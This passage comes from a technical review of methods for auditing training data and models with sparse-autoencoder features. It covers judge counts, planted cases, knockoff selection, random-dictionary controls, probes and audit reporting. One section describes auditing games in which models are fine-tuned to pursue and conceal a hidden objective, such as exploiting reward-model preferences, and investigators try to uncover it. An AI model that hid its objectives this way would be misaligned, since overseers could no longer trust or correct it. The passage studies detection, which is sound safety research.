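The auditor next describes the concept in words that don't depend on the feature, such as "the text discusses the rights of someone who rents their home". A language model or a group of people then checks a random sample from each collection for the concept, without knowing which collection each text came from. The sample must include documents on which the feature doesn't activate.

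Suppose the judge marks 5% of 2,000 documents in the first collection and 4% of 2,000 in the second. This 1-point difference is only 1.5 standard errors, so the feature's 3.5-point gap was mostly a difference in vocabulary.

Peng and colleagues, who propose this safeguard, argue that it makes unreliable features tolerable because the count can refute a hypothesis that a bad feature produces. But it protects only against false findings. If a feature does not activate on a concept in either collection, the judge never checks for that concept.

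Judges also make mistakes, and these matter most for rare concepts. A judge that recognises 95% of real cases and wrongly marks 5% of other documents would report a frequency of 5.9% for a concept that occurs in 1% of documents. These errors have less effect on the difference between two frequencies. If a concept's true frequencies in two sets of documents are 3% and 1%, this judge reports 7.7% and 5.9%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points instead of 2. However, the ratio is badly distorted, and a threefold difference looks like a 30% increase.

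Kantamneni and colleagues provide some evidence on how far to trust language models as judges. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset labelled for grammaticality. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels, while native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check of the dataset. Some of the extra disagreements are probably the models' errors, although grammaticality is harder to judge than whether a text is about renting. Newer models may do better, but the auditor should still have people mark a few hundred of the same documents, estimate the judge's error rates from them, and correct the count with the formula from the previous section.

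### Planting known cases

An auditor can plant any material that the audit is supposed to find, not only harmful documents. If the relevant features fire on all of 30 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten documents of that kind. This assumes the planted documents are varied, since 30 from one template would count as little more than a single test.

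One person should plant the documents and another should read the ranked list, because someone who knows what is hidden can simply search for it.

### Repeating the audit with a second dictionary

An independent count can confirm a finding whichever dictionary suggested it, so a second dictionary is more useful for estimating what the first one missed. Suppose the first dictionary leads to 20 confirmed findings and the second to 15, with 10 on both lists. The first dictionary found two thirds of the second's findings. If the two dictionaries miss things independently, the first also found about two thirds of all findings, so there are about 30 in total, and the two lists contain 25 of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by trapping twice and counting the animals they catch both times.

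Dictionaries tend to lack the same rare concepts, so their misses aren't independent and the true total is likely to be higher than 30. Using a dictionary trained on different data, and preferably with a different reader model, reduces this problem.

### Testing a trained model

The four checks so far concern the data. To claim that a pattern in the data affects a model, an auditor has to change something and observe how the model behaves. Jiang and colleagues did this by running Tulu 3 and a sibling model on new prompts.

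The most direct test of whether a pattern in the data affects a model is to train one copy on the original data and another on the same number of examples with the pattern removed. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, because even runs on identical data can differ. Few outside auditors can afford this for a large model. Prompting the finished model and comparing it with a related model is much cheaper, but any difference could come from something else in their training.

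### Limiting the share of false findings

Before any of these checks, an auditor has to decide which of thousands of features to follow up. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, so it misses many weaker differences. Knockoffs are a less strict method that controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that have no real relationship with the outcome. In an audit, the outcome could be which of two datasets a document comes from.

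The method has four steps:

1. For each feature, generate an artificial copy (the knockoff) that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without using the outcome.
2. Fit a single model that predicts the outcome from all the real features and all the copies together.
3. Subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the real feature's weight, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
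4. Keep the features whose $W_j$ is above a threshold.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many flukes have scores above $t$. For a target rate $q$, the threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.1, 30 features score at least 0.2, and two score −0.2 or lower. The ratio is (1 + 2)/30 = 0.1, which equals $q$, so the auditor can keep the 30 features.

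*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to sentiment in film reviews. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences through Pythia-70M and tested the 512 most active of its dictionary's 32,768 features. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method kept 129 of the 512. If its assumptions hold, on average no more than about 13 of those should be false.

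The test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no signal relevant to the task. It measures what each feature adds to the others, so two features that carry the same information can both fail. It can also miss weak effects.

The 10% guarantee is doubtful too. It requires the copies to follow the same distribution as the real features, but Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, while real feature values are never negative and usually zero. He also reports only one random set of copies, and a different set could select different features.

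Testing only the most active features leaves out the rare ones that a safety audit depends on. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method also can't select fewer than $1/q$ features, which is ten at a target of 10%, so it can shorten a long list of leads but can't confirm an individual finding. It doesn't detect artefacts either. If one dataset's texts nearly always end in a full stop, a punctuation feature really does predict the dataset, and the method should select it.

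### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a good label score shows that a feature represents something the reader model has learned.

One test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each dictionary had the correct number of features and the correct number active. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, while the fourth, Top-K, recovered 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the directions they recovered were common ones. This fits the evidence from Claude that dictionaries lack rare concepts, and it shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss rare directions.

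For real activations, they trained ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three kinds of control in which some parts stayed random:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder learns when the feature should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move during training but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start.
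- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when features fire stay random. Training sets only the firing threshold and the decoder.

The table shows results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing feature values alters one fact (such as which country Paris is in) without altering others.

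| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The average label score was 0.88 for the soft-frozen dictionary and 0.90 for the trained one. No single control matched the trained dictionary on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues say that their controls match trained dictionaries, but their headline figures use whichever control did best on each measure. In 30 comparisons across three layers of the two models, the trained dictionary was significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20.

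The soft-frozen control is also less random than it may seem. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

An audit depends on when features fire, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls use a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the most relevant comparison. It did worse, but with a detection score of 0.638 it still kept about three fifths of the trained dictionary's gain over guessing. Roughly 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7. Among tens of thousands of random firing patterns, some will match almost any broad concept fairly well.

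A high label score, or a feature that separates two datasets, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. An independent judge's count is unaffected, because even a random direction can point to a real difference between datasets. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run an audit with their controls. An auditor could send the candidate findings from a trained dictionary and a frozen-encoder dictionary to the same judge and compare how many it confirms from each. If the judge confirmed equally many from both, the learned features would have added nothing to that audit. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

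### Linear probes and data quality

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples of a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse features with probes and other classifiers trained on raw activations, using 113 datasets and mainly the model Gemma 2 9B.

Comparing the best test scores from each side would favour the side that tried more methods. To avoid this, researchers simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then chooses again with sparse-feature probes added to the set. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding feature probes brought no average gain when examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, feature probes also did no better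 than ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

These tests used only the last token of each text, which may put feature probes at a disadvantage. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised the share of datasets on which feature probes beat ordinary probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use.

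For audits, the comparison on bad data matters more. In CoLA, one feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it fired on were ungrammatical but labelled as correct. A logistic regression on the raw activations later found the same kind of errors. The same study found the punctuation feature mentioned earlier, which predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary authorship probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

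Simple probes can therefore find the same problems, though in both cases the researchers first noticed them through a feature. On the CoLA sentences that the judges considered mislabelled, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe, probably because a probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors. Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages in features. Tools for browsing a feature's examples already exist, and features separate several causes that a probe combines into one direction.

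### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games test whole methods. In the usual design, described in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers fine-tune a model to adopt a behaviour and conceal it, then measure how much a tool helps an investigator find it.

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things that training had never rewarded. Four teams of people who didn't know this looked for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three found the objective by using sparse features, trying to provoke the model, and searching its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not find it.

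The successful teams combined several techniques, so their results don't show how much the features contributed. Semantic search, which ranks texts by how closely their embeddings match a query, was a good baseline. It probably benefited from how the objective was planted, because the training data included documents that described the reward models' errors in plain words.

Four teams are also too few to measure a tool's value. *AuditBench* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigating agent and runs it 16 times for each combination of audited model and tools. The tools include different ways of prompting, methods that read or change activations, and a second model that writes many prompts at once. If an agent succeeds half the time, the success rate measured over 16 runs has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so only a large improvement could be detected on any one audited model.

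Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. According to *Would this change your answer?*, results can vary a lot with how researchers implant the behaviour, and it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results don't count against audits, because they come from tests in which someone names the concept beforehand. Besides the 113 datasets, they cite a comparison over 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods (including asking a language model) detected concepts better than features did. Features do well in tasks where the goal is to find the concept. One of their examples is a study of how a language model writes rhymes. It found an active feature for "rabbit", a concept nobody would have thought to train a probe for, after the model wrote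 a line ending in "grab it" and before it began the line ending in "rabbit".

This explains why a poor detector can still be useful. It also limits the usefulness of features in a safety audit, where many concepts, such as weapons instructions, are known beforehand. A trained classifier or a language-model judge is better for counting examples of those concepts.

The evidence is mixed on whether features are especially good at finding unknown concepts. The results of HypotheSAEs, the Tulu 3 case and ConceptScope support the claim, since features did as well as rival methods or better in all three.

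The punctuation case is evidence against this, because the researchers knew the two classes but not what distinguished them, and an ordinary probe could reveal it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest counterevidence. It compares ways of finding unexpected differences between models, the task for which Peng and colleagues recommend features. The methods were judged on how well the differences generalised and how interesting and abstract they were. An improved method that relied on a language model performed about as well as features and usually described more abstract differences.

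Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with features at a lower cost, so the result depends on how good the baseline is. Features seem to be a cheap source of specific leads, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the best one.

An auditor can combine sparse features with simpler methods. In Jiang and colleagues' search tests, which covered six collections of 10,000 texts, combining features with the best embedding method worked better than using either alone. In an audit, a language model could read a sample of the same documents, and the auditor could merge its leads with those from the features and send the merged list to the judge without saying where each lead came from. The auditor could then compare the share of each method's leads that survived to see which method was worth its cost.

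### What an audit report should state

An audit report should include enough detail for another auditor to repeat the audit and for readers to tell how strong a conclusion each finding supports.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Data | Number of documents, how the auditor sampled them, duplicates removed, and any cut to their length |
| Reader and layer | Exact model version and layer number |
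| Dictionary | Maker, version, type, size, training data, active features per token, and any features the maker removed |
| Pooling | The rule, the cutoff for firing, and any tokens left out |
| Reference data | Its source, and what the auditor matched, such as length or language |
| Thresholds | Minimum difference, minimum count, number of features tested, and the correction for multiple tests |
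| Labels and judges | The models and prompts, and how often the judge agreed with people |
| Checks | Which checks each finding passed, and how many leads failed |

Huang and colleagues showed that the number of active features per token, which is easy to leave out, affects how reliably rare features fire.

The wording of a finding should match the checks it passed. "Feature 20,417 fires in 4% of collection A and 0.5% of collection B" is a lead, while "A judge found advice for tenants in 5% of A and 4% of B, in samples of 2,000" is a result about the data. The report should also include the failed leads. If the independent count didn't confirm 18 of 40 leads, readers can judge how far to trust the unchecked ones.

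The report should also list what the audit could not have seen:

- **Concepts without a usable feature.** These include any that the dictionary's maker removed and any planted cases that the features missed.
- **Text that the reader never processed**, such as the ends of long documents.
- **Concepts missing from both datasets**, which a comparison can't reveal.
- **Very rare material.** For a feature that never fired, the auditor should give the highest firing rate that the sample size still allows.
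- **Behaviour that leaves no trace in the text**, if the audit used a reader model to study another model's answers.
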